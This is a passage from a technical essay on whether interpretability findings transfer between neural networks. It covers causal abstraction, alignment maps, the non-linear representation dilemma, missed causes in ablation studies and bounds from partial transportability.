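- They picked two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, with some for each algorithm.

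As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

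The circuit search is a fairly weak test, since an interpretation only has to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they passed every interchange test. Two researchers could study the same pair of networks, choose different algorithms that both score perfectly, and draw selection diagrams with different variables.

Non-uniqueness doesn't rule out transport, because a mapping with perfect accuracy gives correct predictions for the interventions it covers, however many other mappings exist. Researchers can therefore use any simple model that fits both networks, as long as they state which one. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Non-uniqueness matters more for negative results. If the target doesn't match the algorithm found in the source, the two networks may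 still share a different one.

### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more serious problem. They allow the alignment map to be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
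- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit onto separate neurons in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interchange interventions, which copy values from other runs. Roughly, the proof works because every input produces a distinct pattern in each layer. An invertible function can therefore translate that pattern into the value the algorithm's variable should have and store it in one coordinate. When an experimenter changes this coordinate, the inverse function can return activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The function then carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond distinct patterns and reachable outputs. Sutter and colleagues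 describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

They also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. With linear maps, variables for these equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the difference that could be taken as evidence of where the network computes the equalities. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

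The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task and a simple algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size, including the two smaller models that did not learn it. In the largest model, linear maps came close to 100% only at the end of training, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance fairly closely.

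Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One algorithm, whose variable was a copy of the first input vector, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, because the information seemed to be present in the activations.

### What a selection node means without a fixed class of maps

A difference between two networks' mechanisms can sometimes be represented in the alignment map instead of by selection nodes. Let the source compute $h = x$ and $y = 2h$, and let the target compute $h = x^3$ and $y = 2\sqrt[3]{h}$. Both networks output $2x$. If the maps can only rescale $h$, both mechanisms differ and the diagram needs two selection nodes. If the maps can be non-linear, define $a = \sqrt[3]{h}$ in the target. Then $a = x$ and $y = 2a$, which match the source's mechanisms, so the diagram needs no selection nodes.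 Setting $a$ to 2 means writing 8 into $h$, which gives an output of 4, the same as setting $h$ to 2 in the source.

A selection node has a definite meaning only relative to a stated class of maps. If any invertible map is allowed and the theorem's assumptions hold, two networks that solve the same task never need a node, because both match whatever algorithm the researcher picks. The absence of a node then gives no information about the networks. If the networks give different outputs, at least one node must remain, because the map can't change the inputs or outputs.

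*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* contains a statistical version of the same problem. It treats a relation between two populations as a rule for turning samples from one into samples from the other. A rule that ignores the source samples and always draws from the target's distribution fits perfectly. Allowing a separate rule for each intervention doesn't help, because each rule can still ignore the source. The requirement becomes meaningful when one rule must work for all interventions. If such a rule exists, every effect transports at once. The converse can fail, since each of several effects may have its own transport formula even when no single rule covers them all. The paper calls this the compatibility gap.

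### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem they prove doesn't arise for linear maps, and their Pythia results suggest that these maps track what a model has learned much better. But this restriction would reject the cube-root map, which is exact for every input and every intervention. There is also evidence that real networks encode some information non-linearly. Linear maps can also perform part of the task themselves, since their accuracy sometimes exceeded the network's. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

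A network's symmetries give a somewhat less arbitrary way to choose which maps between networks to allow. Maps between networks trained from different seeds must be able to reorder the neurons in a ReLU layer and rotate the residual stream, but allowing any other transformation requires separate evidence. The researcher also has to fix the scale of each variable, for example by giving it the same variance in both networks, because otherwise rescaling can still move a selection node.

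Another test is whether the map works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear maps for the indirect-object task failed to generalise. This is encouraging, because a map that has only memorised names shouldn't count as a discovery about the network. But the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because the maps did generalise to held-out data from the same distribution, even for random networks. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised network is therefore a useful control. If the accuracy is just as high there, the trained network's accuracy isn't evidence about what training produced.

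A stricter test is to fit the map on one task and then use it unchanged on another. Suppose a map for "the repeated name" is fitted on the John-and-Mary task. If it has found a variable that the network really uses, patching that variable should also have the predicted effect in a question about who owns an object, for example. A map that encodes the answers to the first task shouldn't be expected to work on the second. The colour experiment in GPT-2 Medium was a successful test of this kind, using whole heads from the name task instead of a learned map. However, a failure doesn't prove that the original map was wrong, because the network may use different variables for the two tasks.

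### Causes that single ablations miss

Even with a good alignment map, the shared graph may lack a variable or an arrow. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two reasons for this, both of which come from testing components one at a time.

In overdetermination, several causes are each enough to produce an effect. If two people throw stones at a bottle and both stones hit it at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken without either one of the throws. Similarly, the toy network outputs 1 whenever $A$ or $B$ is 1, so when both are 1, ablating either one alone doesn't change the output. A circuit built from single ablations would therefore contain neither unit. If $B$ is stuck at 0 in the target, a diagram based on that circuit would have no $B$ for the selection node to point to.

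Backup heads are a related case, in which one cause acts only when another is absent. Mueller recommends testing combinations of components and activating components that are normally inactive on an input. In the toy network, switching $A$ on when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which reveals $A$'s role. Mueller adds that no one had yet found strict overdetermination in large language models. The effects of these models' components often add up, so ablating one component still has a measurable effect.

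The other problem is that causal dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker's life. For a network, let

$$b = a, \qquad y = b - a.$$

Suppose the source computes $b = a$ and $y = b - a$. Changing $a$ changes $b$, and changing $b$ alone changes $y$, but changing $a$ leaves $y$ at 0. If the target instead computes $b = 2a$ and keeps the same function for $y$, the diagram's only selection node is on $b$. The source finding that ablating $a$ has no effect on the output is then false in the target, where $y = a$. The local result $y = b - a$ carries over, and combining it with the target's function for $b$ gives the correct output.

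Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a local relationship. Chaining arrows is safer when all the influence passes through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream, but bottlenecks this large are hard to interpret.

The choice of output also affects which arrows appear. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included a layer 3 feature for "the next item in a series" that had no incoming arrows. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output and found a chain of earlier features, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of lists and then of increasing sequences. Two networks could therefore seem to have different graphs just because researchers measured different outputs.

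### Approximate matches and bounds

Real networks seldom match a simple model perfectly. The remaining error acts like a selection node missing from the diagram, since it allows the source and target to respond differently where the diagram treats them as the same. Suppose one simple model correctly predicts 95% of interchange interventions in the source and 90% of the same interventions in the target. The two networks must then agree on at least 85% of them, because the two sets of errors cover at most 15%. (Sun and Toneva's bounds also add up errors in this way.) But the average can hide a systematic difference. If all the target's errors are on prompts with rare names, and these make up 10% of the test, the simple model will be wrong about the target half the time on a new set in which half the prompts have rare names.

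When exact transport fails, a researcher can still look for bounds. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call a quantity partially transportable if the data and the selection diagram give an upper limit on its value in the target. In principle, this limit is the largest value given by any pair of source and target models consistent with the data and the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues show that, for discrete variables, searching a standard family of models is enough to find a limit as tight as the assumptions allow.

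The example about medical warnings shows how this works. The target's prompts are 50% plainly medical and 20% non-medical, with known warning rates of 90% and 20%. The other 30% are the mildly worded medical prompts that activate the feature only in the target. If nobody has measured their warning rate, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, so

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.49 \;\le\; \text{target rate} \;\le\; 0.49 + 0.3 = 0.79.$$

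The true rate was 0.64, in the middle of this range. The simple reweighting gave 0.76, which is also in the range but implies far more certainty than the evidence supports.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* obtains narrower ranges by limiting how much a mechanism can change. Its method learns one approximate map for all interventions and gives each effect an interval that accounts for the map's error and for possible changes in mechanisms and outside inputs. The interval can cover a set of possible targets without any data from the target.

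In the two-unit network, suppose the weight on $h_1$ is 2 in the source and within 0.5 of that in the target, and nothing else differs. On the input $(1,1)$, setting $h_1$ to 2 in the target then gives an output between 4 and 6, while setting it to 0 still gives exactly 1. The reweighted network has a weight of 3, which violates the assumed limit, and its output of 7 falls outside the interval. In the paper's experiments, the intervals contained the true value when the assumed limit was large enough to cover the real change. The learning method assumes linear models that already share their variables, so applying it to trained networks would first require alignment maps.

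Knowing the form of a function can also give an exact answer where a standard selection diagram gives none. In a LessWrong forum discussion, carlos_cinelli describes work with Pearl on medical examples of this kind. The standard diagram allows each function to have any form, so the results follow from the structural model only once the analyst adds some knowledge of the outcome's equation.

This is promising for networks because the architecture often fixes the form of a mechanism. Suppose a researcher knows that the target's output is $y = vh_1 + h_2$ but not the value of $v$. One ordinary run with $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ and an output of 4 shows that $v = 3$. The researcher can then predict an output of 31 after $do(h_1{=}10)$, even if no ordinary input ever makes $h_1$ that large. Without the known form, a selection node on $y$ would block this prediction. Direct contributions to the residual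 stream add up in this way, but later normalisation steps and non-linear layers complicate the overall effect.

### The circularity objection

Transport is meant to save researchers from repeating experiments in the target. But deciding where two separately trained networks need no selection node requires an alignment map, and the standard way to test that map is to intervene in both networks. If those interventions are the experiments transport was meant to replace, the method is circular.

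One reply is that weights and passive activations are easy to inspect. For example, comparing a network's weights before and after a ROME edit locates the only selection node without any experiment. Recorded activations can supply the frequencies in a transport formula or be used to fit a map between two networks, as in the study that transferred tools between 11 language models. If a map fitted only to passive data correctly predicts the result of an intervention, that is much stronger evidence than high accuracy on the kind of intervention used to train a map.

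This reply is convincing for weight edits and for networks that share frozen parts, but much weaker for most other pairs. After ordinary training, nearly all the weights differ, and activations recorded without intervening don't show how a mechanism responds outside its usual range or whether an inactive backup mechanism exists. For a single ablation in an open model, running the experiment is usually easier and more reliable than constructing a selection diagram.

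Transport is more useful when many experiments share one graph. Suppose a simple model has ten binary variables, each with two binary causes. An experimenter can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, giving $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Checking one mechanism takes four tests, one for each setting of its causes, so checking all ten takes 40. If the mechanisms agree and both alignment maps are exact, the results of all the other combinations carry over. Even if the maps need several hundred tests of their own, the total is far smaller than testing every combination. With approximate maps, the saving in tests is less certain because small errors can add up when an experiment changes several variables.

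The objection is weaker for networks that are closed or not yet trained, because researchers usually can't run the experiment instead. But they also can't inspect the weights or activations, so they have to place the selection nodes using training factors and experience with similar pairs. Trott's results, for example, suggest when a previous-token head will form in a new seed, but not whether its effect needs a selection node.

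For the six kinds of pair, the evidence supports the following diagrams:

| Pair | What the networks share | Where selection nodes go | Whether the change is local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned model | Architecture, starting weights and usually axes | Exactly, on nearly every component; approximately, on the stages that account for the new behaviour | Sometimes, as an approximation; exactly, only if most parts stay frozen |
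| Two checkpoints | Architecture, seed and corpus | On nearly every component; by role, where strength or inputs change | Plausibly, for a role that both have; if a mechanism forms in between, few results carry over |
| Two seeds | Architecture, corpus and many roles, but not their positions | Nearly everywhere if matched by number; on fewer variables if matched by role | Not by component; possibly by role |
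| Different training data | Often the broad layout; architecture and seed only in controlled pairs | On mechanisms that the changed data trains, and sometimes on backups | Sometimes, as with copying; but a small change in data can also switch the algorithm |
| Different sizes | Kinds of component, usually vocabulary and often data | On the extra components and nearly all the others; by role, on those that work differently | Possibly by role; by component, only if someone builds the larger network from the smaller |
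| Different architectures | Some features and, at best, a coarse algorithm | On the variables of a simpler model, with a separate alignment map for each network | Rarely by component; possibly by role |
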